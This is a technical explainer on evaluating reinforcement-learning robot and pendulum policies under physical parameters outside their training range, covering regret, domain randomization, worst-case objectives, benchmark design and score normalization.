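# Testing reinforcement-learning policies outside their training parameter ranges, and how physical limits bound the result

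## Policies, physical parameters and the training range

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, through trial and reward, to act in tasks that take many decisions. Engineers who use them for robots and drones mostly run the trials in a simulator, because trials on a real machine are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes the current sensor readings and returns an action. The simulator's physics depends on numerical parameters such as masses, lengths, frictions and motor strengths. A common test of a finished policy is to change these parameters to values that never occurred in training and measure how far the score falls.

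Such a fall has three possible causes. The policy may cope badly with the new physics. The new physics may have made the task harder, or impossible, for every policy, because motors have limited torque and trials have limited time. Or the physics engine, the program that computes the motion, may compute it wrongly. A pendulum example introduces the terms needed to tell these causes apart.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

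In *Pendulum*, a practice task from the widely used software collection Gymnasium, a rod hangs from a pivot. A motor can apply a torque of at most 2 newton-metres in either direction, and the goal is to swing the rod upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the rod straight up from the bottom, so a successful policy has to swing it back and forth to build up enough speed. Each run, called an episode, starts with the rod at a random angle and speed and stops after 200 time steps.

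At every step the simulator computes a reward,

r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 τ²),

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular velocity and τ the torque. The best possible reward is zero, for a rod that stands upright and still without any torque. A rod that hangs motionless costs π², about 9.87, per step. The simulator also has a speed cap, a line of code that cuts a velocity back to a fixed maximum, here 8 radians per second, and so no single step can cost more than about 16.27.

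The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A rod that hangs still for all 200 steps has a return of about −1974. Many authors give later rewards less weight and write the return as r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. When the episode length is fixed in advance, γ can be 1, and the pendulum figures here use that value.

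The pendulum's reward changes with every degree of angle, so a failed attempt earns more if it comes closer. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested policies on a task without this property, MountainCar, in which a car has 200 steps to reach the top of a hill and the policy loses 1 point of reward for every step. A failed episode returns −200 whether the car nearly reached the top or never left the valley. This kind of reward is called sparse because it differs between episodes only when the policy completes the task.

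### Return, ceiling and regret

Now let the rod's mass and length vary. A test condition, written c, is one setting of the simulator's physical parameters under which someone tests a policy. For the pendulum it is a pair of numbers, say a mass of 1.4 and a length of 0.9. Since the start of each episode is random, one episode tells little, and the quantity of interest is the expected return of policy π under condition c:

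J(π, c) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | π, c ].

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses the same quantity for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where c includes the torso mass, ground friction and joint damping. The policy does not receive c as an input and has to do well on whatever robot it controls.

The ceiling is the highest expected return that any policy could reach under a given condition,

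J*(c) = the maximum of J(π, c) over all policies π,

and "any policy" includes one that somebody built for c and nothing else. Some conditions are infeasible, which means that no policy can complete the task under them. A rod may be so heavy that 200 steps of swinging never bring it up from the bottom; the pendulum's equations of motion determine where that begins.

Regret is the ceiling minus the return that the tested policy obtains under the same condition. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, define it in the same way, as the gap between the payoff obtained and the best payoff available in the same setting. Rearranged, the definition reads

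J(π, c) = J*(c) − regret(π, c).

This is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful for comparing two conditions, because any drop in return equals the drop in the ceiling plus the rise in regret. Suppose a policy has a return of −160 with the rod it was trained on and −400 with a heavier rod. The following invented figures all fit those returns.

| | Ceiling J*(c) | Regret | Return J(π, c) |
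|---|---|---|---|
| Rod used in training | −150 | 10 | −160 |
| Heavier rod, case A | −390 | 10 | −400 |
| Heavier rod, case B | −150 | 250 | −400 |
| Heavier rod, case C | −270 | 130 | −400 |

In case A the policy is as close to the best possible return as it was before, and further training could gain 10 at most. In case B a better policy would recover 250. Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell which case applies. A steady return can also mislead. If a lighter rod raises the best possible return to −100 and the policy still gets −160, the policy's regret has grown from 10 to 60.

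Nobody knows the ceiling exactly except in very small problems. Researchers usually substitute a reference policy, often called an oracle, that they train or design for a single test condition. Dennis and colleagues do something similar by training a second agent in the same environment and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. A reference policy cannot beat the ceiling, so apart from sampling noise, measuring regret against that policy underestimates it.

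Not all regret is a fault in the policy, either. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows this with a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, and the process then returns to the start. The condition determines which action is the good one, and the policy cannot observe it. With γ = 0.9, Grand-Clément's formulas give 4.74 for a policy built for the actual condition. A policy that chooses at random every time scores half of that, 2.37. A policy that chooses at random once, remembers the result, and then always takes the right action scores 4.29. The 0.45 shortfall comes from the first guess, and every policy loses at least that much under at least one of the two conditions. Part of the regret in a parameter test is of this kind, because the reference policy was made for the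 mass being tested, while the tested policy has to infer the mass from the motion, if it has the memory to do so.

Errors in the physics engine change both J and J*, so they do not appear as a separate term. The identity holds even if the resulting values are wrong.

### The training range

The training range is the set of parameter values from which training episodes are drawn. For the pendulum, Packer and colleagues start from a default mass and length of 1 and vary both between 0.75 and 1.25 in training. They also test between 0.5 and 0.75 and between 1.25 and 1.5. Testing inside the training range is called interpolation, and testing outside it extrapolation. A policy trained only at the default values has a training range of a single point, so testing it at any other values is extrapolation.

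Engineers mostly cover a training range through domain randomization, drawing new physical parameters for each training episode. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts this with older methods from robust control, which draw a sample of conditions once and keep it. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator, provides a typical example. At each reset, it multiplies the drone's mass by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, thrust by one between 0.85 and 1.15, and drag by one between 0.7 and 1.3, and it varies arm length by up to 2% either way. The parameters then stay fixed until the episode ends.

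*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a drone that balances an inverted pendulum. One was trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times scaled by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, the first averaged 439.89 and the second 642.97, with a wide spread in both cases (±176 and ±232). Both policies faced the same distribution of conditions, so they have the same ceiling, and the difference of about 203 is entirely a difference in regret. The better policy's remaining regret can't be calculated from these two averages.

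### Three training objectives

A training range holds many conditions, and a change to the policy that helps with heavy rods may hurt with light ones. Training therefore needs one number to maximize. The obvious choice is the average,

Average(π) = E[ J(π, c) ], with c drawn at random from the training range.

Plain domain randomization maximizes average performance over the training range. Dennis and colleagues point out that a good average does not guarantee a good result in a particular difficult condition.

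A second choice is the minimum over a set C of conditions,

Minimum(π) = min { J(π, c) : c in C }.

Maximizing the worst-case return is called solving a robust Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task, consisting of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The robust version replaces the single table of probabilities with a set of tables, and the best policy is the one with the highest return under its worst table. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the objective this way in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust training algorithms. Grand-Clément does too, and notes that people commonly interpret it as a game in which the engineer picks a policy and an opponent then picks the physics from C that lowers the return most. The objective assigns no probabilities to the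 conditions in C, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one.

The third choice is CVaR, short for conditional value at risk: the mean return of the worst fraction α of episodes,

CVaR(π, α) = E[ G | G ≤ q(α) ],

where G is the return of an episode with a randomly drawn condition, and q(α) is the value that a fraction α of the returns do not exceed. Rajeswaran and colleagues call it a "softer version" of the max-min objective. Worst-case training is the common name here for training on the minimum or on CVaR, that is, for training that raises the return under the hardest conditions or in the lowest-scoring episodes and leaves the average to look after itself.

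Take ten equally likely masses, and suppose that the rod always starts from the same position and nothing else is random, so that one episode per mass gives J exactly. Let the ten returns be

−140, −140, −150, −150, −160, −160, −180, −220, −500, −1200.

The ten returns sum to −3000, so the average is −300. The minimum is −1200. CVaR at α = 20% is the mean of the two lowest returns, (−500 − 1200) / 2 = −850. At α = 10% it includes only the lowest return, so it equals the minimum, and at α = 100% it equals the average. A cautious policy that earns −350 with every rod has an average 50 lower, but its minimum is 850 higher and its CVaR at α = 20% is 500 higher. Which policy is better depends on whether a rare disaster matters more than a small constant loss in the user's application.

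When chance also affects an episode's score, CVaR over episodes differs from CVaR over conditions. Rajeswaran and colleagues define their objective over conditions, as performance on the worst α fraction of simulated robots. Their algorithm, however, runs one episode on each of many newly sampled robots and updates the policy only on the lowest-scoring episodes. A pendulum episode could be among them because the rod was heavy, or merely because the pendulum started at the bottom.

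No policy can have a minimum above the lowest ceiling in C, because J(π, c) is at most J*(c) under each condition. If the ceiling for the heaviest rod in the ten-return example were −1190, the cautious policy would be impossible, and the best conceivable training would raise the minimum by only 10, however much there was to gain with the other nine rods. Dennis and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with mazes, where an adversary trained to minimize an agent's return is rewarded for walling off the goal. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train a policy against an opponent that pushes the robot about, and they likewise warn that an unreasonably strong opponent can always prevent success. Dennis and colleagues therefore have their adversary look for high regret, which is zero in a maze that nobody can solve. They trace all of these rules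 to the older theory of decisions under ignorance, attributing the average to Laplace, the maximin rule to Wald and minimax regret to Savage.

### Why people test outside the range

Engineers know a real machine's parameters only roughly, so they cannot be sure that the training range includes them. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on racing drones, cites differences between individual drones and complex aerodynamics as reasons to randomize parameters even with an accurate model. Its training varies thrust, drag and inertia by 10% either way, mass by 5%, and the delay before a command takes effect by up to 40 milliseconds. The policies then flew real drones without further training. The 5% range for mass is a judgement, and *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* recommends 20% for a different drone. Testing a policy outside the chosen range shows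 how it behaves if that judgement is wrong.

Other differences never get into the training range. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk on carpet and then has to walk on ice, and argue that nobody can list every parameter in which a simulator and the world might differ. Packer and colleagues intend their outer ranges to represent such edge cases, which a policy must handle in use without having encountered them in training.

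Performance can drop abruptly in such tests. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hopper policies at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, and found that each became unstable and fell over at even slightly different masses. A policy trained on CVaR at α = 10%, with masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, hopped well at every mass they tried. The task was therefore feasible at all of those masses, so the single-mass policies fell because of regret rather than the ceiling.

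Most published comparisons are harder to interpret. Packer and colleagues found that policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, succeeded in 78% of episodes at the default parameters, and scored 71% on interpolation and 48% on extrapolation, averaged over six tasks. They had chosen the ranges by hand so that a policy trained at the defaults would struggle in the inner range and fail in the outer one, and they did not report the best results any policy could achieve. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust algorithms and a number of standard ones across 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust algorithms did better on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. Even the best possible policy would show some of this decline wherever a stronger disturbance also lowers the best achievable result.

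## How a test outside the training range is built

To build such a test, researchers decide which physical parameters to vary, then choose how wide to make the training range, how far beyond it to test, and whether the parameters leave the range one at a time or together. Each decision affects the score. Packer and colleagues made these decisions for six tasks under one set of rules so that others could compare training algorithms on equal terms, and later designs are easiest to understand by comparison with theirs.

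### Three versions of six tasks

Four of the six tasks, Pendulum, MountainCar, CartPole and Acrobot, are small textbook control problems. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole by moving left and right. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing its free end above the bar it hangs from. The other two tasks use simulated walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

Most of the parameters that vary determine how hard the machine can push or how much mass it has to move. In MountainCar, they are push strength and car mass; in CartPole, push strength, pole length and pole mass; and in Acrobot, the length, mass and moment of inertia of the links. For the walking robots, Packer and colleagues vary torso density, joint friction and a factor called power, which multiplies all motor forces. They do not change the goals or reward functions.

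Each task comes in three versions. In the deterministic version (D), every parameter keeps its default value. In the random version (R), the simulator draws each parameter at every reset, independently and uniformly, from an interval around the default. In the extreme version (E), it draws each parameter from two intervals, one directly below the R interval and one directly above it. The values for three of the tasks follow.

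| Task | Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| | Mass | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| | Density | 1000 | 750 to 1250 | 500 to 750, or 1250 to 1500 |
| | Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Hopper | Power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
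| | Density | 1000 | 750 to 1250 | 500 to 750, or 1250 to 1500 |
| | Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

R is much wider for some tasks than for others. Acrobot's parameters vary by up to 25% either way, while the pole's mass in CartPole and the push in MountainCar range from half to five times their defaults. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand to make a default policy struggle, so "random version" refers to how difficult the task is for that policy rather than to a fixed amount of physical change.

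A wider training range also produces a different kind of policy. In videos of HalfCheetah, Packer and colleagues noticed that policies trained at the default values ran with a fairly flat body, while policies trained on R or E leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. The shorter stride was slower under the default condition, but it seemed to prevent falls under conditions where a longer stride would cause them.

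### The extreme version tests only the corners

In version E, the simulator draws every parameter from its outer intervals, so all of them are outside their training intervals at the same time. With two parameters, the possible conditions form four small squares at the corners of a larger square. With three parameters, they form eight small boxes.

For Pendulum, the larger square runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in both directions and has an area of 1. R covers the middle quarter. E consists of four corner squares, each 0.25 by 0.25, which together cover another quarter. In the remaining half, exactly one of the two parameters is out of range, and neither R nor E includes these conditions. With HalfCheetah's three parameters, R and E each cover one eighth of the larger box. The other three quarters are untested, including every condition in which the torso is too heavy but friction and power are in range.

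Version E gives an incomplete picture of what a policy can tolerate, because it contains no case like a robot picking up a load, where the mass changes but the joints stay the same. A low score on E also can't show which parameter caused it, or whether any of them would have caused it alone.

### Nine pairs, and what PPO and A2C scored

Packer and colleagues train a policy on each version and test it on every version, which gives nine pairs. They label each pair by its training and test versions, so DR means trained on D and tested on R. They train each policy for 15,000 episodes and then test it for 1,000. They choose training settings, such as the learning rate, by the success rate on the training version, so the extreme conditions don't influence policies trained on D or R. They repeat the whole procedure five times.

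"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures how often a policy succeeds instead of its return, because physical parameters can affect the reward. An episode of HalfCheetah or Hopper succeeds if the robot walks 20 metres. Pendulum requires the rod to stay within 60 degrees of upright for the last 100 steps, and MountainCar requires the car to reach the hilltop within 110 steps. A slightly heavier torso changes the robot's energy use, and with it the energy penalty, but doesn't change the distance the robot must walk to succeed.

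Three numbers summarize the nine pairs. Default is the success rate on DD, Interpolation is the rate on RR, and Extrapolation combines DR, DE and RE. The table shows them for PPO and A2C, two standard algorithms with no special mechanism for handling changed physics. All figures are percentages for policies without memory, averaged over the five repetitions.

| Task | A2C: Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation | PPO: Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
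|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| MountainCar | 79.8 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Acrobot | 88.5 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| Pendulum | 100.0 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 85.1 | 92.0 | 40.5 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| Hopper | 15.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| Average | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |

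Few individual rows follow the pattern of the averages. PPO's HalfCheetah policy loses almost none of its success inside the range but more than half outside it. Its Hopper policy loses more than half even inside the range. In CartPole, the inner range is too easy to show any difference between the algorithms.

PPO's zero on Pendulum has nothing to do with extrapolation. The policy never learned the task at the default values, which A2C did in every run. Without the Pendulum row, PPO's averages would be 93.9, 78.3 and 58.0. The published gap between PPO and A2C on Extrapolation, about 15 points, is almost exactly what Pendulum alone contributes, since 90.3 points spread over six tasks come to 15. Someone who read only the bottom row might conclude that A2C copes better with unfamiliar physics, when the difference comes from one task that PPO failed to learn in the first place. (Packer and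 colleagues also tested two methods designed for generalization, one of them EPOpt, a form of worst-case training, and found that the plain algorithms mostly did better.)

Hopper illustrates a floor effect, which distorts comparisons when a score starts near zero and has little room to fall. A2C's success rate drops only 14 points between Default and Extrapolation, against 75 for PPO, but A2C's policy could hardly hop even in Default. The proportional losses are similar, since A2C keeps 11% of its default success rate and PPO keeps 12%.

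### What the extrapolation score combines

The Extrapolation score is a geometric mean, the cube root of a product of three success rates:

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

Packer and colleagues report this number but not the three rates behind it, so the figures in this example are invented. One algorithm scores 60% on all three pairs, and another scores 100% on DR, 24% on DE and 90% on RE. Multiplying the three rates gives 216,000 for each algorithm, so both have an Extrapolation score of 60, the cube root of that product.

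An engineer would draw very different conclusions about training from the two algorithms. DE and RE use the same test conditions and differ only in training. Training on the random version leaves the first algorithm's success rate in extreme episodes at 60%, but raises the second's by 66 percentage points. The combined score hides this gain, all of which is a reduction in regret.

RE is the relevant pair for a policy trained with domain randomization. DR and DE measure how a policy trained at a single point performs under mild and large changes, respectively. Two of the three components therefore describe a policy that most engineers would no longer use on a real robot.

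A geometric mean is also very sensitive to values near zero. Rates of 90%, 0% and 80% give a score of 0, but if the middle rate rises to 1%, or ten successes in a thousand episodes, the score jumps to 19. This probably explains the last zero in PPO's Pendulum row. The policies trained on D failed even at the default values, so their rates on R and E were presumably zero in most or all runs. When PPO trained on R, it averaged 31.8% there with a standard deviation of 40, so some of those runs did learn to swing the rod up. But a single zero rate makes the whole score zero, however well those policies did under extreme conditions.

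The extreme version also averages its rates over all the corners of the parameter range, including both light, short rods and heavy, long ones. These corners can differ greatly in difficulty.

### One parameter out of range, or two

A grid covers the combinations between the corners. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 15 × 15 combinations of two parameters, each ranging from 0.1 to 4.5 times its default value. It set the boundary between in-range and out-of-range conditions at 3.0 times the default. The policies controlled four robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The parameters were torso mass and floor friction for Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, and mass and gravity for an inverted pendulum.

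If the 15 values are evenly spaced, ten lie below the boundary and five above. The grid then has 100 conditions with both parameters in range, 100 with exactly one out of range, and 25 with both out of range. Version E of the older protocol would have contained only conditions with both parameters out of range.

In tests outside the training range, Usaratniwart and colleagues found that policies trained with their method still earned high returns on most of the tasks when only one parameter exceeded 3.0. Returns dropped sharply when both did. The researchers conclude that the method adapts to one extreme change but struggles with several at once.

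At least for the inverted pendulum, a simpler possible explanation is weight, the product of mass and gravity. With both factors at 3.0, still just inside the range, the pendulum weighs 9 times as much as it does by default. With mass at 4.5 and gravity at its default, it weighs only 4.5 times as much, half the weight at the in-range corner, yet this condition counts as out of range. With both factors at 4.5, the weight is about 20 times the default. Moving two parameters out of range thus also puts a much larger load on the controller than moving one, and the grid alone can't show whether the number of parameters or the total load causes the drop. A better test would compare a single-parameter change with a two-parameter change that produces the same weight.

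The meaning of "in range" also depends on the method. The policy trained only at the default values, so every other condition is extrapolation for it. A search procedure then adjusted its reward function using the total scores the policy earned under 25 further conditions, with factors between 0.1 and 3.0. For this policy, 3.0 is only the limit of the conditions that guided the search. A second policy, trained with domain randomization, used those 25 conditions as training episodes. Both policies appear on the same grid with the same dashed boundary, but only the second trained across the range inside it.

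The number of training runs also limits the evidence. Over 100 unseen in-range conditions of Hopper, the new method averaged 1,674 and a PPO policy trained at the default averaged 622, with five training runs each. Usaratniwart and colleagues report that none of their differences were statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. Their rank test could not reach that threshold with five runs per method. Two groups of five can be ranked in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079, which occurs when every run of one method beats every run of the other. They report this value for Hopper and the inverted pendulum, so the two methods' results did not overlap on either task.

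### Sweeps of one parameter at a time

A full grid takes a lot of computation when there are more than two parameters. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) varies four properties of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker: mass, inertia, friction and motor torque. It changes one property at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default in steps of 0.1, and keeps the other three at their defaults. Values from 0.8 to 1.2 count as in range. This takes 41 distinct conditions, whereas a full grid with the same steps would take 14,641 (11⁴).

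The sweep for each parameter produces a curve that shows where performance starts to fall and on which side of the training range. Kim and Sreenath found that plain PPO collapsed outside the range and that domain randomization delayed the decline without preventing it. Their method, RAPO, gives more weight in training to the conditions where the policy currently performs worst, and it held up best in all four sweeps. Because each sweep varies only one parameter, the test doesn't show what happens when a heavy robot also has weak motors.

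What counts as one parameter depends on how the simulator describes the robot. Kim and Sreenath change mass and inertia separately, so changing both is a joint shift in their study. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a single factor scales the mass and inertia of the whole body together, so the same change is a single shift. A load on a real robot normally changes both, so scaling them together is closer to real use than varying mass with inertia fixed.

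Kim and Sreenath also tested several changes at once on a drone that carries a load on a cable along a curved path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1.0 m cable, and doubled the range of the random forces and torques that disturb the flight. The drone weighs 0.28 kg, so its rotors had to hold up 0.78 kg, compared with at most 0.53 kg in training. The longer cable also made the load swing more slowly.

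Under these conditions PPO crashed in 40% of 20 episodes, domain randomization in 12% according to the published table, and RAPO in none. RAPO's tracking error rose from 7.6 cm to 9.4 cm. Because RAPO flew the course without crashing, the course was physically flyable, and the other crashes were due to the policies. It is unknown which of the changes caused those crashes. Three further tests, each changing only the load, the cable or the disturbances, would have helped considerably to identify the cause.

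### The two sides of a range

Testing above a training range is often very different from testing below it. MountainCar was the clearest example in the older protocol. Both A2C and PPO scored higher on Extrapolation than on Interpolation, about 90% against 84%. Packer and colleagues suspected that most of the extreme version was easy, because a light car with a strong push reaches the hilltop in a few steps. When they plotted reward across both parameters for policies trained at the default values, rewards were indeed higher in the extreme regions, the largest of which had a strong push. In the same plot for Pendulum, policies did worse in the extreme regions than in the random one, as expected.

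In the random version of MountainCar, the default push of 0.001 lies near the bottom of the interval from 0.0005 to 0.005, so about 89% of random draws give the car a stronger push than the default. PPO with a recurrent network (one with memory) never succeeded at the default values but reached a 63% success rate when it trained and tested on the random version. A success rate averaged over such a range depends as much on where the default lies in the range as on the policy.

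Jeong and colleagues test policies both below and above the training range. They multiply a robot's mass or its ground friction by 1.5^λ, using 40 evenly spaced values of λ between −2 and 2. They train on the 20 middle conditions, with factors from 0.66 to 1.52, and test on the 10 outermost, with factors from 0.44 to 0.53 and from 1.95 to 2.25. They leave out the 10 conditions in between so that no test condition is only a small step outside the training range.

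The published score, however, is one average over both ends. For the two-legged walker with changed mass, three of the six algorithms compared averaged more outside the range than inside it (321 outside against 298 inside, 340 against 270, and 315 against 311). Standard deviations across training runs were between 44 and 77, so each of these differences could be due to chance. Light walkers could also be easy enough to make up for the heavy ones. Separate averages for the two ends would help show which explanation is right, and would need no additional test episodes.

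A test grid can extend beyond the training range in only one direction, and this is easy to miss. The 15 × 15 grid above starts at 0.1, which is also the lower limit of its in-range region, so all of its out-of-range conditions have more mass, gravity or friction than the range allows. It therefore doesn't test floors more slippery than those in the range, even though a robot could easily fall on a floor with almost no friction.

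### Why distance does not measure difficulty

A parameter value farther from the default does not always make a test harder, so saying that a policy "generalizes up to 50%" can mislead. The sweeps of Kim and Sreenath show this in several ways. Raising friction from 1.0 to 1.5, for example, does not change the walker's return, probably because extra grip goes unused once the feet no longer slip. A policy that keeps its full return at a friction of 1.5 has therefore passed a test no harder than the default.

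The curve for inertia is not monotonic. RAPO's policy did better at 0.5 than at 0.6, although 0.5 is further from the training range. Kim and Sreenath attribute this to the way RAPO concentrates training on difficult conditions. They also found that returns fell towards the edges of the training range, and point out that drawing parameters uniformly does not make the episodes equally difficult.

Parameters can also offset each other. In Pendulum, gravity's torque on the rod is proportional to mass times length. In the random version, this product ranges from 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 to 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times its default value. In the four corners of the extreme version, it takes the following values.

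| Corner of version E | Mass × length, relative to the default |
|---|---|
| Light and short | 0.25 to 0.56 |
| Light and long | 0.63 to 1.13 |
| Heavy and short | 0.63 to 1.13 |
| Heavy and long | 1.56 to 2.25 |

In half of the extreme conditions, gravity pulls on the rod no harder and no more gently than it did in training, even though both parameters are out of range. These conditions still differ from training because the length also affects how quickly the rod swings. In the heavy and long corner, the pull can be more than twice the default with the same motor, although all four corners are nominally the same distance from the default. Some corners of a parameter box can even be infeasible, depending on the motor's limits.

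The choice of scale changes the distances too. On a linear scale, 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from 1. On a ratio scale, 0.5 is as far from 1 as 2 is, so a sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 goes further down than up. The factors of 1.5^λ avoid this because they come in reciprocal pairs, such as 0.44 and 2.25. Even on a ratio scale, though, halving a mass and doubling it are not necessarily equally hard.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether a condition's distance from the training conditions predicts its difficulty. In their setting, a policy learns from recorded data and receives a batch of recorded motion from each new condition. A network condenses this batch into 20 numbers, which serve as a code for the condition. The researchers measured how far each code lay from the centre of the training codes. They measured difficulty by the regret of a policy that had not been trained on out-of-range codes.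 Regret here is the shortfall in return compared with a reference policy trained separately for each condition, as a fraction of the reference policy's return.

The rank correlation between distance and regret was near zero both for Hopper with changed friction (0.05) and in a second task where the direction of travel changed but the physics did not (−0.02). Jeong and colleagues had also trained ten networks to predict the robot's next state, and the disagreement among their predictions had a higher rank correlation with regret, 0.40 in the friction task and 0.55 in the direction task. This disagreement reflects how well the training data determine the robot's behaviour under a condition, whatever the numerical distance. It is still a modest predictor, and it requires a set of prediction networks that most tests don't have.

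These codes measure distance inside a network, which need not correspond to the physical parameters at all. For the walker with changed mass, the out-of-range conditions were on average only 0.87 times as far from the centre as the training conditions.

### The score before the shift, and the length of the trial

The in-range condition used for comparison matters as much as the out-of-range conditions. In *PRISM*, Lee and Yu (2026) changed the first layer of a policy network so that it can multiply its inputs together, because equations of motion contain many such products. They tested walking policies on flat and rough ground under six out-of-range settings of friction, robot mass and payload. The new network survived more often than the standard one, and Lee and Yu present this as an advantage that persists outside the range.

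The new network already had an advantage before any shift was applied. On flat ground, simulated humanoids using it stayed up for the full 24 seconds in 92.5% of episodes, compared with 51.0% for the standard network. A policy that walks better in general would probably also survive more often under changed physics. Showing that it copes better with the change itself would require comparing how much each policy's survival rate falls between the ordinary and the changed condition.

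That comparison requires trials of equal length. The out-of-range trials lasted 60 seconds on flat ground and 20 seconds on rough ground, while the ordinary ones lasted 24. Suppose a robot is equally likely to fall in every second of a trial. A policy that survives 24 seconds in 51.0% of trials would then survive 60 seconds in about 19%, and one that survives 24 seconds in 92.5% of trials would survive 60 seconds in about 82%. The gap between the two policies would grow from 42 percentage points to 64 without any change in friction, mass or payload.

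## How results are scored across test conditions

A test over many conditions produces thousands of episodes, and researchers reduce them to a published number in two steps. They first score the policy under each condition, using its raw return, a success rate, a normalized score, or the share of its performance under default conditions that it retains. They then combine these scores into an average, a conditional value at risk (CVaR), or a minimum. The choice of score or of how to combine the scores can reverse the ranking of two policies.

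### Raw return and success rate

Raw return, the quantity the training algorithm maximizes, reflects small differences between two policies that both complete the task. But the reward formula often includes quantities that change when a parameter test changes the physics. Suppose a walking robot earns 1,000 points for distance and loses 200 for the energy its motors use, for a return of 800. With a heavier torso, the energy penalty for the same walk might rise to 260, lowering the return to 740 even though the robot walked just as far.

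For this reason, Packer and colleagues count successes instead. They also note that different software versions of HalfCheetah may have different reward functions hidden in the code, so raw returns from two HalfCheetah studies may not be comparable.

A success rate measures only how often a policy passes a threshold. In Acrobot, an episode can last 500 steps, but Packer and colleagues count it as a success only if the free end reaches its target height within 80. A policy that always needs 81 steps scores zero, the same as one that never moves. The threshold also stays the same when the physics changes. If a heavy car with a weak push cannot reach the hilltop in 110 steps under any policy, the highest possible success rate in MountainCar is zero, even if the car could get there in 150. Counting successes therefore removes the energy penalty from the score, but physical limits can still lower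 the highest score possible.

A success rate can also hide how a policy succeeds. Chen and colleagues tested a simulated drawer-opening robot arm under 14 conditions outside the ranges randomized in training. PPO with domain randomization and SPiDR-PPO, a method that also limits a safety cost, both had a 99.6% success rate. The safety cost is a penalty related to the arm's joint limits. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the permitted cost in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomization did so in none.

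Estimating a success rate precisely also takes many episodes. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error (the typical size of an estimate's random error) is about 11 percentage points with 20 episodes and 1.6 with 1,000.

### Normalized scores and their anchors

Raw returns from different tasks have different scales, so a plain average over tasks mostly reflects the task with the largest numbers. Chen and colleagues avoid this in *RobustRLlib* by converting the mean return R of each task into a normalized score,

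S = 100 (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin).

The two fixed returns, Rmin and Rmax, are called anchors. A return equal to Rmin scores 0, and one equal to Rmax scores 100. For Hopper, the anchors are −20.27 and 3,234.3, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. For HalfCheetah, they are −280.18 and 12,135. Losing 1,000 points of return therefore lowers the normalized score by 31 points on Hopper but only 8 on HalfCheetah. Scores are not clipped, so they can go below 0 or above 100.

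The lower anchor is usually the return of a policy that acts at random. The upper anchors come from several kinds of source.

| Task | Upper anchor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,234.3 | Expert score from D4RL, a public collection of recorded data |
| HalfCheetah | 12,135 | Expert score from D4RL |
| Walker2d | 4,592.3 | Expert score from D4RL |
| Door opening with a robot hand | 2,880.57 | Expert score from D4RL |
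| Open maze | 3.28 goals in 300 steps | Policy trained on recorded data, default physics |
| Lunar lander | 136.9 | Policy trained on recorded data, default physics |
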